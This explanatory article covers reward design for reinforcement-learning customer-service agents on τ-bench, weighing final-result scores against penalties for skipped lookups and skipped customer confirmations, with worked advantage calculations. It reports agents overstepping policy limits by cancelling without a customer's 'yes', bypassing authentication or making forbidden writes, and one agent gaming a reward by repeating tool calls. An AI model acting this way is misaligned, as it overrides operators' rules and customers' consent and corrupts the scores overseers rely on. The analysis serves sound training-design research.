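# Rewarding Required Lookups and Explicit Customer Confirmation in the Training of Tool-Using Agents

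## The rule, the simulated customer and the training score

A tool-using agent is a language model that can write messages and also call functions in a company's software, such as functions that open or cancel a reservation. Companies use these agents in customer service and give each one an operator policy, a set of written rules on what the agent may do and in what order. Some rules concern results, such as a rule that customers cannot change flights on a basic economy ticket. Others concern procedure, such as a rule that the agent must identify the customer, open the record, check that the change is allowed, describe it and wait for a "yes" before making it.

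Developers often improve such agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score can depend only on how an attempt ended, or also on whether the agent took the required steps. Researchers disagree about which is better, and some would not leave the required steps to the agent.

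### The confirmation clause

Much of the relevant research uses *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a retail help desk and an airline help desk, each with a database, a set of tools and a policy document. Some tools are lookups, which only read data, and others are writes, which change it. The retail desk has seven writes: cancelling an order, returning items, exchanging items, and four kinds of modification. The airline desk has six, including booking a flight, cancelling a reservation and sending a compensation certificate.

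The policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before updating the database. In the 2024 retail policy, this applied to "consequential actions that update the database". Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) widened it to any action that updates the database in *τ²-Bench*, the successor benchmark, where the policy reads: "you must list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed." The airline policy has the same requirement. Its bracketed examples leave out cancellation, but a cancellation updates the booking database, and *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) treats the clause as governing the cancellation call. In that paper's sample dialogue, the agent complies by collecting the customer's ID, the reservation number and the reason for cancelling, then asking for a "yes", and the customer replies with a "yes"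 that names the reservation.

An explicit confirmation is a message from the customer agreeing to a specific action after the agent has described it. The customer's opening request does not count, however clear it is, because the agent has not yet described anything.

Operators choose whether to adopt a general confirmation rule, and not all do. The telecom policy in τ²-bench has none. It requires the agent to confirm the price before adding data or changing a plan, but it directs the agent to turn on roaming for a travelling customer at no charge and doesn't mention asking first.

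### Identity, eligibility and the "yes"

It helps to keep three kinds of required step apart, because the arguments for and against training on them differ.

Identification establishes whose account the agent is handling. A retail agent must find the customer's user ID by email, or by name and postcode, even when the customer has already supplied the ID. The telecom policy requires a date of birth with any search by name.

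The agent uses the eligibility lookup to learn what the record contains and whether the policy allows the change. A retail order can be cancelled only while its status is "pending", and the agent should check the status first. For an airline cancellation, the agent must learn the reason and make sure that the customer has not flown any part of the trip. At least one of four conditions must also hold: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. According to the policy, the cancellation tool checks none of this. Other tools do check some things (the retail exchange function returns an error if the order has not yet arrived), so how much the agent must check depends on the tool. *Soteria* (2026) formalizes part of the lookup requirement: before every cancellation call, an earlier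 call must have opened a reservation with the same ID.

Confirmation comes last. The customer gives it in ordinary language, so someone or something has to decide what the customer agreed to. Identification and lookups are easier to check because they are tool calls, and a short program can find their function names and arguments in the log.

The steps also differ in how they affect the result. An agent that never opens the reservation does not know when the customer booked it, so it can be right about eligibility only by luck or by taking the customer's word. An agent that skips the confirmation may still get the same result if its plan was already right. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses the term "outcome-neutral" for constraints like this, where compliance does not determine whether the agent solves the task. The paper also includes required authentication in this category. That seems right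 for a simulation in which every caller is genuine, but authentication would matter a good deal if a caller were an impostor.

### How an episode runs

An episode is one complete conversation, including everything the agent does in it. The agent starts with the operator policy in its prompt. A second language model simulates the customer, using a script that the agent cannot see. The script gives the customer's identity, wishes and preferences. In one τ²-bench retail script, the customer wants to remove an air purifier from an order. If that is impossible, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. The simulator's instructions are to reveal this information gradually, as the agent asks for it, and to invent nothing.

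The customer opens with a request. At each turn, the agent either sends a message or makes a tool call, but not both. A tool call runs as ordinary code on the database and returns the same result every time, while the customer's replies vary from run to run. The customer sees the messages but not the tool calls, so the customer can't tell whether the agent opened the record and learns of a write only if the agent mentions it. In the original benchmark, the agent gets at most 30 actions, and the conversation normally ends when the customer model outputs a stop marker.

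A program then scores the episode by comparing the final database with a target that the task's writers set beforehand, and by checking that the agent told the customer any facts the task requires. This score is the final-state reward, which is either 1 or 0 in τ-bench. The comparison is fair only if each task has exactly one right ending, so Yao and colleagues reran tasks and reworded the scripts until they saw no ambiguity left, with more than 40 trials for each retail task. Sierra, the company behind both benchmarks, says in its announcement, *𝜏²-bench*, that a completed task changes the simulated environment in a measurable way, so researchers need neither subjective grading nor a language model as judge.

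### How far to trust the simulated customer

The customer's "yes" comes from a language model, so the quality of that model directly affects the value of a confirmation. Barres and colleagues had two annotators check each conversation in a set for mistakes by the simulator.

| Domain | Conversations with a simulator error | With an error that prevents success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
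| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

The telecom customer does better because it has its own tools (a simulated phone), whose state limits what it can plausibly claim. The confirmation clause applies only to the airline and retail customers, which have scripts but no tools.

A simulated customer can approve a wrong action or refuse to confirm correct information. In one τ-bench conversation, a customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a dimmer one, preferably one with an AC adapter. The agent picked the wrong lamp, and the simulated customer authorised the exchange without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues list this as a limitation, but add that real customers vary in the same way and that handling them is the agent's job. In *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their simulated customer sometimes refused to confirm its own address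 because the script did not contain the full address.

The simulated customers used in training are also almost always helpful and fully informative, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Not Every User Says It All*. They gave each sentence in the customer's replies a 40% chance of being replaced with a mark meaning "inaudible". The success rate of a small model trained on the retail desk with fully audible replies then fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. An agent that learns to ask for a "yes" from customers who nearly always give one gets little practice with hesitation, partial answers or silence.

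### From a score to a change in behaviour

A score of 1 or 0 does not by itself say how strongly to reinforce an episode. A success on a task that the agent always solves carries little information, and a success on one that it nearly always fails carries a lot. The method that most of the work here uses, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, handles this by comparing attempts at the same task with each other. The agent makes several attempts, the program scores each, and an attempt's group-relative advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

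$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Training makes the agent's choices in an attempt more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the success gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of these numbers but not their signs.

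Under this formula, the agent learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Li and Shi stress that this happens both early in training, with tasks the agent always fails, and later, with tasks it always solves. Such groups can take up most of the computing budget. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a spoken-language agent on τ²-bench tasks, with four complete episodes per task and a frozen copy of the same model as the caller. Nearly every attempt failed at first, and only 16% of the groups produced any learning signal from the final-state reward. They then added 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracted 0.1 for each failed one, so their training no longer tests the final-state reward alone.

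The other property is that, in the plain version, every turn of an episode receives the same advantage. As Bao and colleagues point out, a turn that asks for a missing date gets the same credit as one that repeats a failed search. If an attempt beats its group's average, training reinforces the useful lookup in it, the pointless one, and the decision to go ahead without asking. A final-state reward makes a required step more common only if attempts that include it succeed more often than attempts that omit it. That is quite likely for an eligibility lookup, but for a confirmation it depends on how often the customer's answer catches a mistake, and the lamp conversation gives little reason to expect that to happen often.

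### Four runs of one task

In the example used throughout, a customer with two flight bookings asks the agent to cancel one of them. The agent has properly identified the customer, and the policy permits that cancellation. The conversation can then go in four ways.

| | Opens both bookings | Asks for a "yes" | Customer's answer | What the agent cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Yes | Yes, naming the right booking | "Yes" | The right booking |
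| Run B | Yes | No | None | The right booking |
| Run C | Yes | Yes, naming the wrong booking | A careless "yes" | The wrong booking |
| Run D | Yes | No proposal that leads to a write | None | Nothing |

Run A is what the operator wants. Run B ends with the same database, so a scorer that checks only the final state gives both runs the same score. Run B is a non-compliant success, meaning that the result is correct although the agent skipped a required step. It is also an assumed confirmation, because the agent treated the opening request as permission. Yao and colleagues recognized this gap when they designed the benchmark, noting that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful episode. Their example is an agent that issues a return without explicit confirmation.

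Run C repeats the lamp conversation in an airline setting. The agent does the lookups, describes the action and receives a "yes" from the simulated customer, but it cancels a trip the customer meant to keep. Someone who checks only the procedure will find nothing missing. In Run D the agent makes no unauthorised write, but it doesn't help the customer either. Leaving the database unchanged is correct when the policy forbids a request. Here the policy allowed the request, and the customer leaves with both bookings still in place.

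Runs B and C are awkward to compare because the agent in Run B broke a rule but gave the customer what they asked for, while the agent in Run C followed the rule and the customer lost the wrong booking. A training score has to rank these two runs, even if its designer hasn't thought about the order.

### Three answers on offer

The simplest approach is to score only the final state of the database. This reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute. On this view, the agent should be free to reach the correct state in its own way, and training will preserve the lookups that matter because attempts without them fail.

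Another option is to add a path reward, a part of the score that depends on how the agent proceeded. Li and Shi argue for keeping the outcome reward and penalising forbidden actions along the way, such as those taken before their preconditions hold. *SENTINEL* (2026) applies a version of this to the retail domain of τ²-bench, cutting the reward by 0.5 when the agent writes to the database without the authentication steps the policy requires.

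The remaining option is to enforce the steps in software, with a gate that blocks a write until its preconditions are met. Thinker, an agent built by Wu and colleagues, works this way on the retail desk without any training. The first call to a write tool is a dry run that checks the parameters, changes nothing, and returns a message for the agent to put to the customer. The real write happens only after the agent passes on a "yes". This kind of gate would have stopped Run B at the cancellation call but let Run C through.

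## The case for scoring only the final result

Supporters of scoring only the final result say lookups and questions matter because they prevent mistakes. If mistakes lower the score, nobody has to decide in advance which steps the agent needs.

### What the score contains

The τ²-bench score shows what "the right result" means in practice. Barres and colleagues define five checks, and each task uses only some of them. Fan and colleagues, who trained the voice agent described earlier, write the score as a product:

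$$R = \prod_{k \in B} r_k, \qquad r_k \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $B$ is the set of checks the task uses, and $r_k$ is 1 if the episode passes check $k$.

| Check | What an episode needs to pass |
|---|---|
| Database | The final database matches the one that results from replaying the target writes on a fresh copy |
| Communicated facts | The agent's messages contain every required piece of information |
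| Required writes | The log contains the right write calls with the right arguments |
| Device state | The customer's simulated phone ends in the required condition, such as having mobile data on |
| Natural-language assertions | A written statement about the conversation is true, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause |

The score is a product, so a single failed check brings it to 0. In one task from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, refund a particular credit card, and include "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. An agent that makes the correct return but mentions only one amount scores 0.

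Two of the checks, required writes and natural-language assertions, depend on the log as well as the end of the episode. The check for required writes covers only whether a call occurred, not what the agent did beforehand. A task's writer could use an assertion to require a "yes" before the write, but then the score would no longer depend on the result alone. EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists "policy compliance verification" as a feature. Under the formula, though, breaking a policy rule lowers the score only if it makes one of the task's checks fail.

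Fan and colleagues kept this score for training, though they added the small tool-call bonus described earlier. They wanted the training reward and the benchmark score to measure the same thing, so that any difference between speech and text would come from the channel. The score also doesn't depend on how the conversation sounded, so a clumsy speaker and a fluent one get the same credit for the same result. These are good reasons to use the score for a fair comparison, but they don't show that it produces the best agent.

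### Why leave the steps unscored

An agent that makes a wrong write already loses the whole reward. Run C, in which the agent follows the procedure but cancels the wrong booking, scores 0. Fan and colleagues observed agents giving in to insistent callers and making changes that the policy forbade. The database check fails such an episode without a separate rule about authorisation. On τ-Voice, a separate voice benchmark that uses the same tasks, the share of tasks with a wrong write fell from 23% to 10% after training. The tool-call bonus may have helped by discouraging misheard arguments, but it also adds 0.1 for any write the tool accepts, including a forbidden one. It is therefore reasonable to give the final-state score some of the credit for the drop.

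Agents can also reach the same result by different routes. A retail agent can find a customer in two ways, and the airline agent in the running example can open either booking first. Yao and colleagues allow for this by letting the dialogue and the lookups vary while the writes and the required facts stay fixed. The trained voice agent asked callers to spell their names, retried lookups with corrected spellings, and switched to a different search key when the first one failed. The reward did not specify these tactics, and a scorer with a fixed list of steps might have counted some of them as errors. This argument is weaker against a looser rule, such as requiring the agent to open a reservation at some point before cancelling it.

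A third attraction is that a checked end state is hard to fake, because the agent has to change the actual records. Fan and colleagues looked for signs that their agent had succeeded by stalling or by retrying until something worked. Its success rate on τ-Voice rose from 24% to 53%, while the average number of agent turns fell from 26 to 24 and tokens per task fell by 5%. These results are good evidence against stalling but weaker evidence of good procedure, since an agent that stops asking for confirmation also uses fewer turns, and confirmation was not among the three behaviours the researchers tracked.

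Scoring the steps also had a poor reputation when scoring only the final result became popular. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using a learned model to score intermediate steps. Steps are hard to define, it is hard to tell whether they are correct, and a model trained against a learned scorer ends up exploiting it. DeepSeek was training mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and practice has changed since. Fan and colleagues reward tool calls that succeed, and SENTINEL deducts points for writes that lack the required authentication. A program can check both from the log, so DeepSeek's third reason, about exploiting a learned scorer, does not directly apply. It still applies if a language model has to judge whether a customer really agreed.

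Even a simple bonus can change what the agent is aiming for. *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (2015), a paper on spoken dialogue, points out that modifying the reward generally changes the optimal policy. An exception is potential-based shaping, in which each bonus equals the change in some measure of progress, so the bonuses cancel over an episode and the best behaviour stays the same. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus is not of this kind. At 0.1 per successful call, ten unnecessary lookups are worth as much as a completed task, before discounting. Their agent did not learn to exploit this, but scoring only the result avoids the risk.

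### When the result teaches the agent to ask

A short calculation shows when an agent trained this way learns to ask for a "yes". Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's planned write is correct, and let $c$ be the reward it loses by asking one question, as a fraction of the reward for a completed task. Suppose the customer notices and corrects any error.

If the agent acts at once, its expected reward is $p$. If it asks first, it always makes the right write in the end and receives $1 - c$. Asking is better when

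$$1 - c > p, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad 1 - p > c.$$

The agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is greater than the penalty for asking, $c$. With $c = 0.02$, an agent that is 95% sure should ask, because its expected reward is 0.98 if it asks and 0.95 if it doesn't. An agent that is 99% sure should go ahead without asking.

τ²-bench makes no explicit charge for questions, but they can still be costly. Each one uses up part of a limited number of steps and gives the simulated customer another chance to make an error. Training may add a further cost. Fan and colleagues discount later rewards by 1% per turn, so a success that arrives one turn later is worth about 0.99 when the agent decides whether to ask. That puts $c$ at roughly 0.01.

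The assumption that the customer catches every error is generous. If the customer catches only a fraction $q$ of the agent's errors, the expected reward for asking is $p + q(1-p) - c$, and asking is better only when $q(1-p) > c$. For an agent that is 95% sure, with $c = 0.02$, the customer has to catch more than 40% of errors. If the customer approves whatever the agent proposes, like the one in the lamp conversation, asking only lowers the expected reward.

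A designer who wants more questions does not have to reward them directly, however. In τ-bench, cancelling the wrong booking and cancelling nothing both score 0, although the first does more harm. If a wrong write scores $-L$ instead, acting at once pays $p - L(1-p)$, and with a careful customer asking is better when

$$(1 + L)(1 - p) > c.$$

With $L = 4$ and $c = 0.02$, the agent that is 99% sure should now ask, since $5 \times 0.01$ is more than 0.02. The score still depends only on the result. This seems the best reply to the worry that final-state rewards make agents reckless. A company that fears wrong cancellations can penalize them heavily and let the agent learn when to check.

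The inequality compares averages, but training compares attempts within small groups, which creates a practical difficulty. For example, an agent that is 95% sure might make four attempts, acting at once in three and asking in one, again with $c = 0.02$. About 86% of the time, the three that didn't ask all succeed and score 1, so the one that asked comes last with 0.98. In the plain version of GRPO, its advantage is then only −0.015, and the occasional group in which another attempt fails more than makes up for that.

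Fan and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Doing so here would turn −0.015 into about −1.73, while an attempt that asked would get only about +0.55 when one of the others failed. Training would then discourage asking, even though asking has the higher expected reward and the penalty per question is small.

### Systems that learned when to confirm

Long before language-model agents existed, researchers on spoken dialogue studied when a booking system should confirm what it had heard and when it should go ahead, because their speech recognisers often got the words wrong. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) describes how they treated this choice as planning under uncertainty. The system cannot observe what the caller wants, so it keeps a probability for each possibility and chooses the action with the highest expected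 long-run reward. This kind of model is usually called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

In Williams's example, a system that sells tickets between three cities receives +10 for the right ticket, −10 for the wrong one and −1 for each question. If $p$ is the probability that its best guess is right, acting at once has an expected reward of $20p - 10$. Asking one perfectly reliable question and then selling the right ticket gives 9, so the system should ask whenever $p$ is below 0.95. According to *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (2021), the most common reward for such systems is +20 for success and −1 per turn, which gives the same threshold. In simulation, the POMDP system outperformed one that tracked only a single guess about what the caller wanted, and its lead grew as recognition errors became more frequent.

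*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. In each of 42 situations, the system had two options, such as confirming the name of a town or moving on. It chose between them at random during 311 training calls from 54 AT&T employees. A call earned +1 if the system searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. The number of questions the system asked did not affect the reward.

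The researchers used these calls to estimate the best option in each situation. The resulting system confirmed mainly when the speech recogniser's confidence was low, with different cut-offs for activity, place and time. With 21 new callers, the completion rate was 64%, compared with 52% during training. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), though it was significant on a version of the measure that gave partial credit. Among the fixed strategies that some training calls happened to match, the best was to ask open questions and always confirm, and the learned strategy was not significantly better. NJFun is therefore decent evidence that a system can learn when to confirm from task success, but weaker evidence that selective confirmation beats a blanket rule.

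NJFun's questions carried no penalty, so it is a little surprising that it learned to skip any confirmations. With $c = 0$, asking a careful customer can never be worse than not asking. Some of the estimates were probably noisy, since eight situations came up fewer than ten times each. Asking may also have introduced errors, because the system could mishear the answer. Williams reports an overall accuracy of 92.1% for a yes/no recogniser in commercial use at AT&T.

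The comparison with today's agents has limits. NJFun confirmed what it had heard, and only before a search, which doesn't change the database. A text agent receives the customer's words intact. Fan and colleagues found misheard values in 32% of speech episodes, compared with 2% of the corresponding text episodes. The remaining uncertainty for a text agent is mostly about what the customer wants and what the policy allows, and the customer's "yes" can settle only what the customer wants.

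### When the agent is already right

As $p$ approaches 1, the agent gains less from asking. At $p = 1$, following the confirmation rule does not change the outcome, so a final-state reward cannot teach it. Raising the penalty for wrong writes does not help, because the agent makes none.

The four cancellation runs show that the reward may do little to teach the agent to ask for confirmation, even when some attempts fail. Runs A and B score 1, and Runs C and D score 0. The average is 0.5, so A and B each get an advantage of 0.5, while C and D each get −0.5. The agent asked for a "yes" in Run A, which training reinforces, and in Run C, which training discourages. Runs B and D, where it didn't ask, split the same way, so this group has no net effect on whether the agent learns to ask.

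A defender of final-state rewards can accept this and reply that the customer in Run B lost nothing, since the agent cancelled the right booking. The final database state was correct, but the operator's policy required a "yes" from the customer whether or not the agent was right. An agent that learns to skip the question when it is confident relies on its own estimate of $p$.

Yao and colleagues knew in 2024 that an agent could earn full reward after making a change the customer hadn't confirmed. They kept the reward because it was fast to compute and faithful, and because the tasks were already hard enough for the models of the time. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. A year later, Barres and colleagues reported 74% and 56% for GPT-4.1 on revised versions of the two domains. As agents improve, the difficulty of the tasks becomes a weaker reason to keep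 this reward, and agents that are right more often also have less reason to ask for confirmation under it.

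## The case for rewarding the steps

Li and Shi start from agents that get the right result by breaking rules. Their examples come from the kind of work done by Pine AI, Li's employer, whose assistant makes phone calls for users. An agent might call outside business hours, call someone who has declined contact, or bypass a bank's authentication, and still settle the billing dispute. A final-state reward gives that agent full credit. They add that breaking such rules often makes success more likely, because shortcuts save time. The effect is probably smaller on a simulated help desk, where asking a question takes the agent little extra effort.

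The other half of Li and Shi's argument concerns what a program can check. Halfway through a conversation, it is hard to tell whether the agent is making progress, but much easier to tell that it has just called the cancellation tool without opening the reservation. Li and Shi call environments like this "asymmetric verifiers" because such environments can detect bad moves reliably and with little computation but can't certify progress. If breaking a rule doesn't change the final state but software can easily detect the breach, the obvious step is to include the breach in the training score.

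Li and Shi also tried using a language model as the checker. On a small customer-service task, a 1.7-billion-parameter agent trained with penalties from a fixed rule ended with 0.38 violations per episode. When a copy of the agent's own model applied the same penalties, the agent ended with 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. The checker caught every real violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported had not happened, and Li and Shi blame those false alarms for the worse result. The fixed rule worked better but was still unreliable. Its success rate averaged 0.33 across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one run that solved the task and two that failed would produce.

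The lookup fits this argument better than the "yes", which the checker has to interpret. The designs below assume that it does so correctly.

Developers of large models already use similar penalties. Xiaomi's report on its own model, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes deductions for malformed tool calls and invalid tool names. These deductions apply to the faulty segment of an attempt, because outcome rewards can reinforce faulty steps. Malformed calls are easier to detect than missing confirmations, though, because finding them doesn't require interpreting what the customer said.

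### Bonuses for reading before writing

The simplest design adds small amounts to the score when the agent makes calls in a sensible order. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, built synthetic copies of two Atlassian products, the issue tracker Jira and the wiki Confluence, and trained small models to work in them. In the hardest scenario, the user asks for a new sub-task under an existing issue and a new page under an existing page. The agent should read the existing issue and page, create the sub-task and the new page, and then optionally read the results back. A program scores the log of tool calls as follows.

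| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct arguments for the sub-task (5 × 0.10) | 0.50 |
| Correct arguments for the page (4 × 0.10) | 0.40 |
| Reading before the write and checking after it (0.15 per product) | 0.30 |
| Completing both writes | 0.15 |
| Missing write | −0.25 each |
| Invalid arguments, by product | −0.25 each |
| Duplicate write | −0.15 each |
| Call to a tool that does not exist | −0.15 each |
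| Call beyond the sixth | −0.05 each |

The program then clips the total to between 0 and 1. It awards the bonuses for order only if the agent also produces a usable write, so the agent can't get them by reading and stopping. One early attempt read and stopped, and it scored 0.

The positive components add up to 1.35, but the score is clipped at 1.00. An agent that gets every argument right and completes both writes has at least 1.05 points without reading anything, so it scores 1.00 whether or not it looks first. The bonus for looking first therefore matters only while the agent is still making other mistakes. That is fine for teaching a model to produce valid calls, but it is a weak way to keep an agent doing a required lookup once it is good at the task.

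In all four scenarios with a usable reward, the trained agent scored higher than the same 4-billion-parameter model working from a prompt alone. The average reward rose from 0.35 to 1.00 for creating a page, from 0.52 to 0.95 for labelling pages, from 0.68 to 1.00 for creating a sub-task, and from 0.92 to 1.00 for the combined scenario. In the published example from the combined scenario, the trained agent reads both parents before it writes. But each scenario had only 6 to 12 prompts, and Vissa and colleagues tested the agent on the same prompts they had trained it on. They also didn't train a comparison agent on the final result alone, so we can't tell from the gains what the bonus for reading contributed.

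The fifth scenario, in which the agent changes a ticket's status, went wrong because its reward gave 0.25 for every tool call, up to a maximum of 1, and deducted nothing for unnecessary calls. The untrained 4B model already averaged a perfect score, and in one attempt it received the full reward after calling the status-change tool nine times.

### A score for the share of rules kept

A designer with many rules can score the fraction of them that the agent keeps. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write each rule as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A program then goes through the log of tool calls, finds the formulas that fail, and computes a compliance score:

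$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of rule $i$ and $V$ is the set of rules the agent broke. In their benchmark, rules about the whole sequence of calls have a weight of 4, rules about the order of two calls have 3, and rules about a call's exact arguments have 1. They kept the weight for arguments low because one early arithmetic error makes every later argument wrong. With a higher weight, those errors would wipe out the score of an agent that had followed the procedure.

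It takes some care to write "no cancellation before the lookup and the 'yes'" in this language. The language has a ready-made test, Before, which is true when the first call to one tool comes earlier than the first call to another. But the test is false if either call never happens, so an agent that correctly refuses to cancel would fail it. The "weak until" operator, written $\mathsf{W}$, avoids this. The formula $\varphi \,\mathsf{W}\, \psi$ means that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ becomes true, or holds to the end if $\psi$ never does. For each reservation $r$, the rule is then

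$$(\neg\,\text{cancel}_r \;\mathsf{W}\; \text{lookup}_r)\;\wedge\;(\neg\,\text{cancel}_r \;\mathsf{W}\; \text{yes}_r)$$

where $\text{cancel}_r$ is true at the moment the agent calls the cancellation tool for $r$, $\text{lookup}_r$ when it opens $r$, and $\text{yes}_r$ when the customer agrees to cancel $r$. An agent that never cancels anything satisfies both halves. The subscript matters for a customer with two bookings, because opening one of them shouldn't permit the agent to cancel the other.

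AgentLTL's log contains only tool calls, so it doesn't record the customer's "yes". To check for it, a developer would have to add the customer's messages to the log as events or write a custom test that reads them, which the language allows. Such a test is only as reliable as the code that decides what counts as agreement.

If the two halves of the rule have equal weight, Runs A, C and D from the running example all score 1, and Run B scores 0.5. (Run A is the compliant success, Run B skips the question, Run C cancels the wrong booking after a careless "yes", and Run D cancels nothing.) On compliance alone, the customer who got the right result comes last. Elkoussy and Perez don't train on compliance alone, however. Their reward is

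$$R = 0.5\,C + 0.25\,\text{Acc} + 0.25\,e^{-d}$$

where Acc is the score for the final answer and $d$ is the number of edits that separate the agent's tool calls from a reference log. A missing call counts as 1 edit and a right call with wrong arguments as 0.5. If a wrong result scores 0 for accuracy, Runs A to D receive 1.00, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.59. The average is 0.75, so training would neither encourage nor discourage Run B. On their arithmetic tasks, this mixture raised both compliance and correctness.

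### The four runs under five scores

A path reward can be a large or small penalty or credit, and the designer can add it to the final result or multiply the two. The table below shows five such scores applied to the four cancellation runs. The figures are hand calculations, not experimental results. Each cell gives the reward, with the group-relative advantage in brackets.

| Training score | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
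|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 1 (+0.50) | 1 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.50) |
| Result, minus 0.3 for a write without a "yes" | 1 (+0.575) | 0.7 (+0.275) | 0 (−0.425) | 0 (−0.425) |
| Result, same penalty, plus 0.2 for asking | 1.2 (+0.675) | 0.7 (+0.175) | 0.2 (−0.325) | 0 (−0.525) |
| Result multiplied by compliance | 1 (+0.75) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Penalty only | 0 (+0.075) | −0.3 (−0.225) | 0 (+0.075) | 0 (+0.075) |

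A penalty of 0.3 separates Runs A and B, but Run B still has a positive advantage, so training still makes the unconfirmed cancellation more likely. For a penalty of $\lambda$, Run B's advantage is

$$(1-\lambda) - \frac{2-\lambda}{4} = \frac{2 - 3\lambda}{4},$$

which is negative only when $\lambda$ is above 2/3. Even the deduction of 0.5 that SENTINEL makes for missing authentication would leave Run B with +0.125 in this group.

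A small penalty can still help. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the two runs in which the agent asked have a combined advantage of +0.15, and the two in which it didn't have −0.15. Under the final-state reward, both sums are zero. The penalty therefore encourages the agent to ask, provided that it asks in some attempts. If a group contains three attempts like Run B and one like Run D, nothing rewards asking, and each unconfirmed cancellation gets an advantage of +0.175.

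Adding a credit of 0.2 for asking widens the gap between Runs A and B and lowers the penalty needed to discourage Run B, from 0.67 to 0.53. The credit also goes to the agent in Run C, which asked about the wrong booking. Run C now ranks above Run D, even though the customer in Run D still has both trips and can call again.

Multiplying the result by compliance gives Run B no reward, the same as cancelling the wrong trip. An operator who regards any unconfirmed write as a failure may want this. But it makes rewards sparser, because an attempt must both succeed and comply to earn anything. Early in training, many groups would contain no such attempt, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

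With the penalty alone, an agent that does nothing scores as well as one that does the job properly, which leads to the collapse Li and Shi call the inaction trap.

### When every attempt succeeds

The threshold is 2/3 because the two failures in the group lower the average, so Run B stays above it unless the penalty is larger than that. Suppose the agent has improved and all four attempts cancel the right booking, two after asking and two without. All four then get the same final-state reward, and the agent learns nothing from it. With a penalty of 0.3, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.7, and the advantages are +0.15 for asking and −0.15 for not asking. Any penalty above zero now discourages skipping the step. The path reward therefore works best with capable agents, which have the least left to learn from the final-state reward.

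Li and Shi make the general point with the variance of rewards within a group. If $O$ is the outcome, $\Phi$ a score for the path and $\beta$ its weight, then the reward is $R = O + \beta\Phi$ and

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O, \Phi).$$

When all attempts succeed or all fail, the first and last terms are zero, leaving only $\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$. A penalty creates this variance whenever some attempts break the rule and others don't, which is common early in training. A progress bonus creates it only if some attempts get further towards the goal than others, and on a hard task they may all make no progress.

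Li and Shi saw both effects in software repair. They first tested a progress score, the fraction of hidden tests that the agent's fix passed. It was zero in all 156 attempts by a 30B model, so the model could not have learned from it. On a separate set of bugs, they trained an 8B agent that solved practically none of them. With the outcome reward, the agent made about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With credits for running tests and making edits, and penalties for repeating a failed command or editing without testing, the figure rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. Part of that rise came from actions that the credits directly rewarded. The penalised behaviours also became rarer, but the agent still solved none of the bugs.

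The covariance term explains why the original four runs are a harder case. Run B, the only one that broke the confirmation rule, also succeeded. With $\Phi = -1$ for Run B and 0 for the others, the covariance is −0.125, and a penalty of 0.3 reduces the variance of the rewards from 0.25 to 0.19. Run B's success still raises its reward by more than this penalty lowers it.

### A penalty on the call itself

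The calculations so far produce one total per episode, so a penalty for Run B also counts against the lookups the agent did properly.

Li and Shi's method, RLVP, keeps the outcome reward and adds a separate reward signal for the steps. Before each action takes effect, a rule engine checks the current state and the proposed action. If the action breaks a rule, its tokens receive a penalty of $-\lambda$. If it meets an outstanding requirement, its tokens receive a credit of $+\beta$. In Run B, the cancellation call would receive the penalty, at the turn where the agent could have asked instead.

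RLVP also normalises the two channels separately before combining them. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, describes how the reward with the largest variance can dominate when a trainer sums several rewards before normalising them. In the four runs, the outcome reward has a variance of 0.25, while a penalty of 0.3 has a variance of only 0.017.

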